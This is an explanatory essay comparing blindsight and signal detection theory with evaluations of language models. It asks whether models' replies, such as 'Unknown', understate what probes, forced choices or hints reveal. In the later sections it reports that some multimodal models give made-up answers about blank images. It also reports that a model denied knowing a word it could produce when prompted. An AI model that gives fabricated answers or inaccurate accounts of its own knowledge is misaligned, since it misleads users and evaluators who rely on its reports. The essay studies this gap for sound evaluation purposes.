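# Do evaluations that rely on what language models say underestimate what they can do?

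## Reports, forced choices and how to tell ability from caution

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to a stimulus there when asked to guess. This condition is called blindsight (*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*). Language models sometimes show a similar mismatch. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, took true-or-false questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

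In both cases, judging by the first reply would have meant rating the ability too low. Evaluations of language models often rely on replies, so they may systematically underestimate what models can do. They can also overestimate it, since a model may claim abilities it lacks, and a second, indirect test may give credit for ability that is not there. Caution alone may explain the mismatch between reply and ability in either case. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that the patients do see, only badly.

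A verbal report here means whatever a subject or a model says when asked. Evaluators collect three kinds from models. The most common is an answer to a question about the world. The second is a statement about the model itself, in which it says whether it can do a task, how sure it is, or why it declined. The third is an explanation of how the model reached its answer, written either afterwards or as reasoning text beforehand. Ling and colleagues collected all three on the same kind of question. They recorded the reply "Unknown", had the model choose whether it gave that reply because it was not capable of answering or because the question had no determinable answer, and examined the reasoning that came before the reply.

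Answers, a model's statements about itself, and its explanations each need a different check. An answer can be checked against an answer key. A model's statement about what it can do has to be compared with a separate measurement of its ability. Checking an explanation requires knowing what computation the network performed, which is much harder to determine. In one conversation, a model can solve a problem, deny that it could, and describe a method that does not match its computation.

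Many current evaluations do not score what a model says about its own work. For example, the evaluator gives the model a faulty program and runs tests on the repaired version, or passes a finished proof to software that checks every step. The worry about reports therefore applies only to short-answer and multiple-choice tests, tests that allow the model to decline, self-assessments, and the reading of reasoning text for signs of what a model knows.

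### From prompt to text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer adjusts the list for each token in the light of the tokens before it. These lists are the model's internal states. After the last layer, a final step converts the state at the end of the prompt into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula, which Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

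p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

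The printed answer thus carries less than the model computed. Suppose the probabilities for the next token are 45% for "Unknown", 40% for "True" and 15% for "False". At temperature zero the output is "Unknown" on every run, and a reader of that output learns nothing about the wide lead that "True" has over "False". Strike out "Unknown" and the same numbers give "True". (In practice an evaluator strikes it out by rewording the prompt, and a new prompt changes all the numbers somewhat.)

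Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through further training on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when people or automatic checks have scored them well. Post-training also affects when a model declines. In principle, it could change how readily a model commits to an answer while leaving what the model learned from text mostly unchanged, so researchers like to compare a base model with its post-trained versions. Ling and colleagues did this with Olmo-3-7B, a small open model.

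Researchers can also examine the model's internal states instead of its output. To build a probe, they might run the model on a few thousand statements, half true and half false, record the internal state at one layer for each, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from those states. If the classifier succeeds on new statements, the states at that layer contain information that correlates with truth. That information may be about something else, such as wording, and the model may not use it when it writes. Some of the success may also come from the classifier's own training, since it was given the right answers.

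The logit lens, which needs no training, feeds the state at an intermediate layer straight into the model's final step, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks tokens by how likely the model would be to output them if that layer were the last. Ling and colleagues used the method to follow the probability of "Unknown" through all 33 layers of Olmo-3-7B. Readings from early layers may be unreliable, because nothing in ordinary training fits those layers to the final step.

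### Sensitivity and criterion

When a subject says "nothing there" but then guesses correctly, the two answers come from different kinds of test. In yes/no detection, the subject says whether something was present. In forced choice, the subject must pick one of the given options. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, explains how the two relate. It is mainly used to separate a subject's ability to detect something from their willingness to report it.

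Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a person looking down a street on a foggy night, who half hears footsteps and half sees an outline. The theory assumes that all such cues add up to a single quantity of evidence. On average there is more evidence when someone is there than when the street is empty, but the amount varies, and occasionally an empty street yields more than an occupied one. The observer therefore can't avoid mistakes, but can set a criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to say "yes, someone is there".

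In Landy's account, the criterion should depend on how often the signal occurs and how bad each kind of mistake is. Airport baggage screeners have reason to report a bomb on weak evidence because missing one is a disaster, but also reason to require strong evidence because almost no bag contains one. Post-training may similarly shift a language model's criterion if it penalises wrong answers more heavily than "I don't know".

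Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the hit rate, the share of trials with a stimulus on which the subject says yes, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of blank trials on which the subject says yes. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.84) about 1. Then

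d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence on stimulus trials and the average on blank trials, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the subject cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. The criterion, c, is how far the subject's cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two averages. The subject is reluctant to say yes if c is positive and eager to say yes if it is negative.

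Forced choice in its classic form presents a stimulus in one of two places and has the subject say which. No cut-off is needed, since the subject can just compare the evidence from the two places and pick the larger. The difference between the two amounts averages d', and because the variances of independent quantities add, its standard deviation is √2. The subject is right whenever the difference falls on the correct side of zero, so for an unbiased observer

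proportion correct = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. There is a second route to this number. Move the criterion from very strict to very lax, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting, and the area under the resulting curve equals the proportion correct in forced choice. Studies of language models often report that area, under the abbreviation AUC or AUROC.

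A subject might have modest sensitivity, d' = 1, and a very strict criterion, c = 1.5. If the average evidence is 0 on blank trials and 1 on stimulus trials, the midpoint is 0.5 and the cut-off is 1.5 above it, at 2. The subject then says yes on about 2% of blank trials, because the cut-off is two standard deviations above their average, and on about 16% of stimulus trials, because it is one standard deviation above theirs. Judged by yes/no answers, the subject misses about five stimuli in six, but in forced choice the same subject scores Φ(0.71), or about 76%. The table adds a neutral subject and an eager one, both with the same sensitivity.

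| Criterion | Says yes when a stimulus is shown | Says yes when nothing is shown | Correct in two-option forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.5 (strict) | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| c = 0 (neutral) | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| c = −1.5 (lax) | 98% | 84% | 76% |

The strict subject looks nearly blind and the lax one nearly perfect, though they differ only in caution. Only the blank trials reveal that the lax subject also reports a stimulus when there is none. Even the neutral subject scores 69% on the yes/no test and 76% on the forced-choice test, because a forced-choice trial supplies two pieces of evidence and a yes/no trial supplies one. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, give both response bias and such task differences as reasons why a gap between two tests does not by itself establish perception without awareness.

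Measurements on people fit the theory reasonably well. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, measured the faintest pattern that their subjects could detect with a d' of 1. They gave the same people yes/no and forced-choice tests, and the two sets of thresholds differed by less than half a decibel on average.

A larger study, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), measured people's caution in reporting what they saw. In one experiment, people were judging the arms of a cross when an unexpected line appeared. Of those who then denied noticing anything unusual, 63.6% still picked the side on which the line had appeared. A later experiment used a moving shape instead of the line, and some people were shown no extra object but were asked the same question.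 About 71% said yes when there was an object and 7% when there was none. These rates give a d' of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, which means that people were good at detecting the object but leaned towards answering "no". Each person gave only one such answer, so these values describe the group and don't show how much any one person who denied noticing the object had perceived.

Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, applied the same reasoning to a laboratory imitation of blindsight. They disturbed the visual cortex of healthy volunteers with magnetic pulses just after a tilted bar had appeared. In their second experiment, when volunteers reported no awareness of the tilt, they still named it correctly 63% of the time, which by the usual standard would count as unconscious vision. But sensitivity (d') was no higher in forced choice than on the yes/no question,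 and pulses to a control site away from the visual cortex produced the same pattern. A strict criterion for reporting awareness was enough to explain the result. Whether it also explains blindsight in patients with real damage is harder to settle and is disputed.

### Applying the theory to models

A model that may reply "True", "False" or "Unknown" has three responses, whereas the detection task has two. Lesmes and colleagues treat a task with the replies Yes, No and Not Sure by giving the subject two criteria, and the subject replies Not Sure when the evidence falls between them. Suppose a language model works the same way, that true and false statements differ by one standard deviation of evidence, and that the model answers "True" or "False" only when the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint. It will then reply "Unknown" to 62% of the questions, and if it is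 made to choose on those questions, it will get 61% right. Any cautious subject with some sensitivity should therefore score above chance when "Unknown" is removed, and a figure such as 66% need not mean that the model has separate knowledge that its replies cannot express.

The simple formula for d' assumes that evidence is equally spread out for right and wrong answers. Cacioli ran three small, older models through 168,000 question-answering trials and measured how well the average log-probability a model gave to the tokens of its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The spread of this evidence was unequal in all 42 conditions. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d' then changes with the criterion even when the real overlap does not, so small differences in d' between models mean little unless someone has checked the spread.

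Cacioli also tested whether temperature acts on a model as a change of criterion acts on a person, and found that it does not do so cleanly. A person in a detection experiment sees the same picture however cautious they are, whereas a model at a higher temperature may generate a different answer. One of the three models, a base model, fell from 59.2% correct on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0. For models, d' and c are therefore best taken as ways of sorting results rather than as descriptions of what happens inside the network.

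Forced choice has weaknesses too. Landy notes that people often favour one of the two intervals in which a stimulus might appear, and a model may likewise favour a particular option or position, so a careful evaluator varies the order. The lack of blank trials is probably the more serious gap in tests of models. For a model, a blank trial is a question that has no answer, or none the model could know. If every question is answerable, a model that knows little and one that is merely cautious can give the same number of "Unknown" replies, and a model that never declines is not penalised for it. Removing the "Unknown" option will usually raise the score on such a test, but on unanswerable questions it turns every correct "Unknown" into a false answer.

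## What blindsight patients can do, and what the tests show

Late nineteenth-century evidence suggested that people without a primary visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles most signals from the eyes, could not see at all, and that monkeys probably could not either. In *Roots of blindsight*, Weiskrantz, the psychologist who coined the word blindsight, recounts how experiments on monkeys began to undermine this view in the middle of the twentieth century. Monkeys that had lost the region on both sides of the brain kept some spatial and pattern vision. In the 1960s Cowey found that monkeys with damage on one side grew more sensitive over months of testing, and that the blind part of their visual field shrank.

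Human patients, unlike monkeys, can say whether they see anything. In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost asked patients with this kind of damage to move their eyes towards a light in the blind part of the visual field. Their eyes moved towards it, although they said they were unaware of the light and had only guessed. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* reports that a later team repeated the experiment with the same result, and that when that team's patients were asked to say whether a light had appeared, they did no better than chance.

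Weiskrantz and colleagues followed in 1974 with a study of a patient known as DB, who said that he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the experiments. When DB guessed the position of a light by moving his eyes, his eye movements matched its position only weakly. He was much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger, especially if the target was large. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. DB's apparent ability to locate the light therefore depended on whether he pointed with his eyes or his finger.

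Much of the later work concerns GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at age eight. As a boy he often walked into lamp-posts on his right. When forced to choose between answers, he can judge which way a stimulus is moving, in some conditions almost without error, and he can tell emotional expressions apart, as Phillips reports. Other patients have no such ability. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve people who were blind in half of the visual field tried to detect a stimulus and judge emotion, gender and shape. Their scores ranged from 44% to 55%, and none differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

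A high forced-choice score can also suggest more vision than the patient has. DB could tell X from O, which suggested that he could see shapes. But he fell to chance when Weiskrantz gave him figures whose lines had matching orientations, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. GY could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly, which suggested that he could see colour. But Alexander and Cowey found that he lost this ability if they uncovered the patch slowly or if it appeared while his eyes were shut. When the choice was between red and blue, his score fell from 92% correct to 48%. They concluded that GY was responding to how much a sudden event stood out, rather than to colour, and that red and green events stood out to different degrees.

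### Seeing nothing and feeling something

Patients who deny seeing do not all mean the same thing. Researchers call it type 1 blindsight when a patient reports no awareness of any kind, and type 2 when the patient feels that something happened but denies that the feeling is visual. The same patient can show both, depending on the stimulus. GY compared his experience of a moving target to a black shadow on a black background. Another of Weiskrantz's patients, EY, could reach for a light but said it looked like "nothing at all".

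What patients report depends heavily on how the question is worded. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright spot at many positions in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it, but when they told him to press if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. EY had shown the same change years earlier. Phillips interprets this as a shift of criterion, in which the patient has the same weak visual experience under both instructions but is more willing to call it awareness than sight.

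Michel and Lau offer another explanation in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* Patients may learn that certain bodily effects, such as a twitch of the eyes, tend to follow a stimulus, and so could know that something had appeared without any experience of what it was. Such unspecific awareness could not explain how they tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. Michel and Lau add that DB sometimes did better under conditions in which he reported no experience at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his experience was guiding him.

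Some patients seem to sense when a stimulus is present in the blind field, but score at chance when they have to detect or identify it in forced choice. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) calls this condition blindsense. Half of the patients in one group fitted this description. Earlier studies may have missed it because they never offered "I felt something" as an answer. The condition is still disputed. Phillips (2019) re-examined the raw data for two of the patients and attributed their results to very strict criteria in the detection task, which make sensitivity hard to estimate.

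### The case for dim vision and cautious reports

In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith asked whether blindsight needed a special explanation. Light might scatter from the blind part of the visual field into the healthy part, islands of cortex might survive the damage, or the patients might see very badly and demand a lot of evidence before saying they see something. Brain scans have since made surviving cortex unlikely for some patients, though not for DB, whose surgical clips have prevented a careful scan. The dispute is now mainly about whether the patients see badly but are cautious about reporting it.

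Phillips has developed this idea furthest. He holds that the patient has a single conscious signal, weak and very unlike ordinary sight, and applies a strict criterion to it. GY's criterion is indeed extreme in yes/no detection. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, measured it in 1998 at about 2, compared with about 0 in forced choice. If his sensitivity were 1.5 in both tests, those criteria would lead him to say yes to only 11% of the stimuli in yes/no detection but get 86% right in forced choice.

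If Phillips is right, patients should sometimes admit to seeing, and GY does. In one experiment, the researchers told him where the targets would appear. He got 97% or 98% right at two of the positions, reported awareness on more than 60% of those trials, and remarked that he was "seeing a lot". Awareness and accuracy should also rise and fall together, and in a study of motion by Zeki and ffytche they mostly did. In most blocks of 50 trials, GY either reported awareness and did well, or reported none and performed at chance. But in a cluster of blocks he reported no awareness and still scored well above chance. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that he had grown bored or tired and stopped bothering to say yes. That may be right, but it is a guess, and these are the blocks that made blindsight interesting.

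Michel and Lau rely more on a comparison between the two halves of GY's visual field. Persaud and colleagues showed weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he discriminated equally well on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Tiredness or a cautious personality would have affected both sides. GY was also equally willing to bet money on his answers for either side, so he was not generally timid about the blind side. But his bets on that side matched his correct answers less closely. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall, but not which of his answers were correct.

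Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can recognise a stop light as accurately as anyone else by using the position of the lamp. If what GY experiences on the blind side is strange enough, he may well apply a different standard before calling it awareness. Michel and Lau doubt that people can do this so freely, since experiments suggest that healthy observers struggle to keep separate criteria for different places. They also ask what makes the experience less visual, given that GY uses it to make visual judgements. Phillips can point to the missing colours and shapes, but it is still an inference that these losses explain a report rate of 3%.

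### Sensitivity in the two kinds of test

Changing the criterion does not change sensitivity. If yes/no detection and forced choice differ only in criterion, they should therefore give the same sensitivity once the experimenter corrects for the factor of √2 that favours forced choice. Azzopardi and Cowey compared the two in GY. With moving targets the sensitivities agreed, and a strict criterion was enough to explain why he denied seeing things that he could detect. With stationary striped patterns they did not agree, so a difference in criterion alone does not explain that result. *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, by Brogaard and Gatzia, reports that GY was more sensitive in forced choice than in yes/no detection at each of four levels of contrast in that experiment, and that people with normal vision showed no such gap.

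Brogaard and Gatzia argue that the charge of bias fails because forced choice already controls for bias. This misses part of Phillips's point. He accepts that forced choice measures what GY can do, but he thinks the bias affects GY's yes/no answers, which are the only evidence that GY is unaware.

Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later proposed an explanation for the gap that doesn't require a second, hidden source of information. The calculation of yes/no sensitivity assumes that the subject keeps the same criterion throughout. If GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, his answers would be less consistent, and the calculated sensitivity would be too low. If the criterion varied as much as the evidence itself, a sensitivity of 1.5 would come out as about 1.1. Forced choice would be unaffected because it needs no criterion. GY's answers did depend on his earlier ones in a way that fits this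 explanation.

It is less clear why GY's criterion would vary for stationary targets but stay stable for moving ones. Phillips suggests that GY has little past experience of such stimuli to anchor it. Michel and Lau object that this should apply to everything in the blind field, unless GY makes more everyday use of motion there, and they know of no evidence that he does. They propose instead that GY consciously sees the moving targets and can base his criterion on what he sees, but has nothing to base it on for stationary ones. Phillips also warns that the √2 rule does not always hold, even in healthy people. But it held for GY's sighted field and for moving targets in his blind field, so a general failure of the rule would not explain why it failed only for stationary targets in his blind field.

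*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) compared forced-choice and yes/no tests in two macaques whose primary visual cortex had been removed on one side. In the forced-choice test, a target appeared in one of two positions and the monkey looked at it for a juice reward. In the yes/no test, some trials had no target, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still on those trials. Both tests used identical targets in the same session. In the part of the visual field affected by the damage, the two monkeys found the target on 94% and 92% of forced-choice trials. In the yes/no test, they looked at the target on only 51% and 58% of the trials in which it appeared. If they had detected targets equally well in both tests, the expected yes/no figures would have been about 88% and 85%.

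Any faint stimulus might produce such a gap, so Yoshida and Isa also showed very low-contrast targets on the healthy side, where the two tests agreed. They then varied how often a target appeared, which shifted the monkeys' criterion, and calculated sensitivity from all the results. On the damaged side, sensitivity was still lower in yes/no detection than in the other test. Caution can't explain this, because the monkeys were biased towards "yes" on that side, the opposite of GY's bias. A criterion that varied from trial to trial could still explain part of the difference. Also, a monkey that keeps its eyes still is choosing a response to get juice, which may be quite different from a person saying they saw nothing.

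The remaining disagreement is largely about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a policy for answering, so the patient has the experience but declines to report it. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level of activity that the visual system must reach before there is any experience. They cite an experiment in which researchers altered neural activity in the visual cortex of mice, unpredictably from one trial to the next. The animals' criterion moved while their sensitivity hardly changed, and it moved too fast for a deliberate change of policy. If blindsight raises this perceptual criterion, GY's strict answers reflect a lack of visual experience. Phillips answers that one criterion is simpler than two, and that a perceptual threshold should not shift because an experimenter says "aware" instead of "see". Michel and Lau ask what result could show a loss of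 awareness at equal sensitivity if every difference in criterion counts as reluctance.

Phillips and his critics accept the measurements of d' and c but disagree about what they mean for experience, so more measurements will not settle the dispute. They disagree much less about GY's ability, and both sides agree that he can detect and discriminate things whose presence he denies.

### Changing the scale

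Most of these experiments gave the patient two answers, seen or not seen. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) tested whether a finer scale would change the diagnosis. The patient, SL, was a 45-year-old woman who had lost all of her left primary visual cortex to a stroke. Stimuli appeared in her blind field for 72 milliseconds. She chose between two options for one feature, such as vertical or horizontal for orientation, and then said whether she had seen that feature or guessed. She completed 320 trials for each of five features.

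SL said she had guessed on nearly every trial for four of the features, and on 56% of trials for contrast. Her guesses were better than chance for everything except the direction of a moving grating. By the usual definition, this was type 1 blindsight. In a second experiment, she rated her experience on a four-step scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience, or a clear one. She reported some experience on 65% of trials, compared with 11% in the first experiment, and when she reported none, she was no better than chance. The table gives her accuracy on the stimuli that both experiments used, with an asterisk where it was reliably above 50%.

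| Feature | Said "guessed" (two-answer scale) | Said "no experience" (four-step scale) | Said "brief glimpse" (four-step scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 56.9%* | 55.1% | 53.3% |
| Colour | 60.4%* | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Contrast | 61.0%* | too few trials | 65.5%* |
| Direction of a moving grating | 53.3% | 52.8% | 48.4% |
| Direction of a moving bar | 55.3%* | 47.4% | 50.6% |

Mazzi and colleagues conclude that SL has poor but conscious vision, and that the two-answer scale had hidden it. Phillips takes the result as support for his view. The figures only partly support this conclusion. If SL's successful guesses in the first experiment had come from glimpses she was too cautious to report, she should have succeeded on the trials where she reported a glimpse in the second. Michel and Lau point out that for four of the five features she did not. For example, she told colours apart in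 the first experiment but showed no ability to do so in the second, whether or not she reported a glimpse. She did succeed for contrast, but she reported no experience on fewer than 1% of those trials, too few to show how she would have done without any. Dividing the trials among more categories also makes chance harder to rule out. A score of 55.3% on 288 trials counted as above chance in the first experiment, but 55.1% on about 126 trials did not in the second.

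SL could tell when something was there when she used the graded scale. In the orientation sessions she reported at least a glimpse on 60.5% of trials with these stimuli and on only about 1% of blank trials, a sensitivity of 2.5. Her criterion was 0.99, which is still cautious. (Mazzi and colleagues describe this value as a bias towards reporting, but with so few false alarms it must be a bias against reporting.) So she could detect the pattern quite well but couldn't say which way it pointed, which is close to the opposite of classic blindsight.

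An earlier patient, GR, also appeared to have type 1 blindsight when she answered yes or no, but on the graded scale she was accurate only for stimuli she said she had seen. That study used only 33 trials, spread over eleven positions and three durations, so her unseen stimuli may have been the briefest ones in the positions where her vision was worst. Together, the two cases show that a patient's classification can depend on which answers the patient is allowed to give. They are weaker evidence that the correct guesses came from conscious vision.

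### Doing the opposite

A person who knows where something is can name that place or deliberately name another. Persaud and Cowey tested whether GY could do both with what he picked up on his blind side. A striped patch appeared in either the upper or the lower part of the field, and GY had to name the part where it had *not* appeared. As the contrast rose, he got better at this on his good side and worse on his blind side. At high contrast on his blind side, he named the patch's actual position on 62% of trials, almost the same as the 64% he scored when the task was to name it. If he had been able to use the same information to name the other position, he should have named the actual one on only about 36% of trials.

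Derrien and colleagues describe the usual interpretation, that the information guides a direct response but does not reach the processes that would let GY reason with it. Phillips thinks that a strict criterion for judging that he saw the patch explains the failure just as well. GY may have followed the natural rule of going with the stronger impression, as before, unless he actually saw the patch, in which case he would choose the other place. He hardly ever judged that he saw it, so he rarely switched. Phillips also finds it odd that unconscious information could guide a slow, voluntary choice but not the reverse of that choice.

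Phillips's explanation seems to imply that GY could be coached. If he were told to reverse his hunch on every trial, whether or not he saw anything, he should get close to 36%. Without such coaching, he could use the information when the experimenter asked for it directly, but it didn't help him in a task that needed one more step. Anyone relying on that kind of test would have put his ability below chance.

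### People with healthy vision who notice nothing

Blindsight patients are rare, and GY had taken part in experiments for years. Researchers can find many more people who deny seeing what was in front of them by studying inattentional blindness. People busy with a demanding task often fail to notice an unexpected object in plain view, most famously a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Researchers have usually taken a "no" to the question "did you notice anything unusual?" as proof that the participant did not see the object.

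Nartker and colleagues, including Phillips, tested that assumption in five preregistered experiments with more than 25,000 people. Participants who said they had noticed nothing then had to choose the object's position, colour or shape. In three of the experiments, a quarter to a third of participants got blank trials, which earlier studies of inattentional blindness had lacked. The analysis pooled participants' single answers as if they all came from one subject.

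In all three experiments with blank trials, people leaned towards "no". They may have been unsure whether what they glimpsed counted as unusual, wanted to avoid a follow-up question they couldn't answer, or worried that a "yes" would look like a lapse of attention. Yet people who denied noticing anything still chose better than chance, as a group, in every experiment. This was true even of the 204 people in the third experiment who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. Their sensitivity to which side the object was on was 0.34, which corresponds to about 60% correct.

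People were still cautious when the object stayed in view for longer. In the fourth experiment, they counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a display while a black or white shape crossed it for five seconds. About 57% missed the shape, and the criterion was stricter than with a brief flash (0.85 compared with 0.31). Those who missed it seemed to know its colour rather well, with a sensitivity of 0.82. But people were much more likely to miss a shape that differed in colour from the squares they were watching, so anyone who had noticed nothing could work out that the shape was probably in the other colour.

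The fifth experiment removed this clue by making the shape orange or green. Sensitivity to colour fell to 0.12, which for an unbiased subject is about 52% correct. For shape it was 0.23, or about 55%, and for the side of the display it was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent knowledge of colour in the fourth experiment therefore probably came from inference, and the remaining sensitivity was real but very small.

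Nartker and colleagues suggest that inattention may weaken awareness without abolishing it, and that people then report conservatively, understating the awareness that remains. The pooled answers fit that interpretation, but a score of 60% could arise either because everyone caught a faint trace of the object or because one person in five knew the answer and the other four guessed.

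## What carries over to language models, and what counts as a capability

In the inattentional-blindness experiments, each person could be surprised only once, so nobody could tell which of the two explanations for a score of 60% was right. Evaluators can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times, and each run starts with no memory of the others. If the model scores 60% on a set of two-option questions, repeated runs show whether it answers each question correctly about 60% of the time, or answers a fifth of them correctly every time and the rest at chance.

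A blindsight experiment has four parts, and each has a rough counterpart in a test of a language model.

| In the clinic | In a test of a language model |
|---|---|
| A light or pattern in the blind field | A question, document or picture in the prompt |
| The patient's report of having seen nothing | "Unknown", "I don't know", or a statement that the model can't do the task |
| The patient's guess between given options | The model's answer when the prompt does not let it decline |
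| The experimenter's record of what appeared | The answer key |

The stimulus has the loosest counterpart in language models. A patient's guess relies on information that arrives with the flash of light, and the experimenter knows exactly when it arrived. A model that answers a factual question receives the whole question, but the fact has to come from its training text, and evaluators often can't tell whether that text contained it. Its failures are therefore closer to failures of memory than of sight. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took its design from research on the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't produce a word but would recognise it.

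The comparison with sight works better when the answer depends on something in the prompt. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes tests of nine models that accept both pictures and text. One condition used blank images, providing the blank trials that most tests of models lack. A probe could detect from the models' internal states whether the image was blank, yet the models gave made-up answers about blank images at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. The worst model did the opposite of GY, answering as if it had seen something in a blank image.

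An answer key is also less certain than a record of which lights were on. Xia and colleagues gave models a definition and asked for the word, and they had another model judge whether each definition fitted only one word. When three graduate students checked 210 items, their majority verdict matched that model's on only 66%. If a definition fits two words, a model may give a good answer and still be marked wrong.

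### Reports that come from training

GY can say that he saw nothing and then name the direction the target moved, so his report and his guess are separate acts. In most tests a model only answers, and evaluators treat that answer both as its performance and as a report of what it knows. If it replies "Unknown", they can get a guess only by asking again with a different prompt.

Evaluators have much better access to a model than doctors have to a patient. They can record every internal state, retrain a copy of the model, and compare it with the original.

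A model's reports are harder to interpret than a patient's. Most patients learned to talk about seeing while their vision was intact, and they still use those words accurately for the healthy part of the visual field. A model learned "I don't know" from other people's writing, and post-training then changed how often it uses the phrase. Xia and colleagues let fourteen models reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. For 1,503 English definitions, Gemma-3-27B gave this reply 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times. The number of words that a model recognised but couldn't produce varied far less, from 132 to 521. How often a model gave the reply depended mainly on its model family, which fits the idea that post-training sets the frequency.

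A model may also lack the habit of reporting a state that affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a pattern associated with pain to a model's internal states. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the pattern without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model's failure to report the state was therefore poor evidence that the state was absent. Its reports after training are also hard to interpret, because they show what the model can learn to say, not what it would have said without training.

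The question is only whether a model's replies suggest more or less ability than its results on another test. Answering it doesn't require a view on whether models experience anything.

### Three standards for a capability

Whether a reply understates an ability depends on what counts as having the ability. Under the strictest standard, ordinary use, the model must do the task when someone asks in a normal way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability in roughly this way, as average performance that stays well above a baseline across many similar questions and despite small changes in wording. Under a looser standard, elicitation, the model need only do the task with some prompt or after modest training. Under the loosest, decoding, it is enough that a probe or similar tool can read the relevant information from the model's internal states, whatever the model writes.

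In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, whether the model has the capability depends on which standard is used. They asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without seeking input from others. The expected answer was "unilateralism". The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, although it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", the model gave the right word in all 20 attempts. It never did so in another 20 attempts without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter, so neither luck nor the mere presence of a hint explains the result.

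| Standard | Evidence | Did the first answers understate the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0 correct out of 21 | No |
| Elicitation | 20 correct out of 20 with the first letter | Yes |
| Decoding | No reading of the word from internal states before the hint | Not known |

The model's statement about what it knew was no more reliable. After the researchers rejected its answer, they asked whether it knew the word, and it said no.

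The first letter is part of the answer, and a person who has forgotten the word may not be able to supply it. They could try all 26 letters, but someone would then have to pick the right word from the model's answers. The model might be able to do this itself, since it recognised the word among four options, though choosing among 26 candidates of its own would be harder. Whether the model "can" name the word therefore depends partly on how much work the user is willing to do.

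### Knowledge and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished a creature's competence, its underlying knowledge, from its performance in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to make the same distinction for machines.

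A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tract can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Likewise, if serious elicitation fails to bring out an ability in a model, that should count as evidence that the model lacks it.

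Changing the test can also overstate an ability. Image classifiers have confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". Firestone describes an experiment in which people saw such patterns and had to choose from a few of the classifier's labels. They tended to pick the label the classifier had given. Presumably they chose the best label on offer without thinking they were looking at a crossword. A language model may likewise pick the right multiple-choice answer because that answer resembles the question more than the others do.

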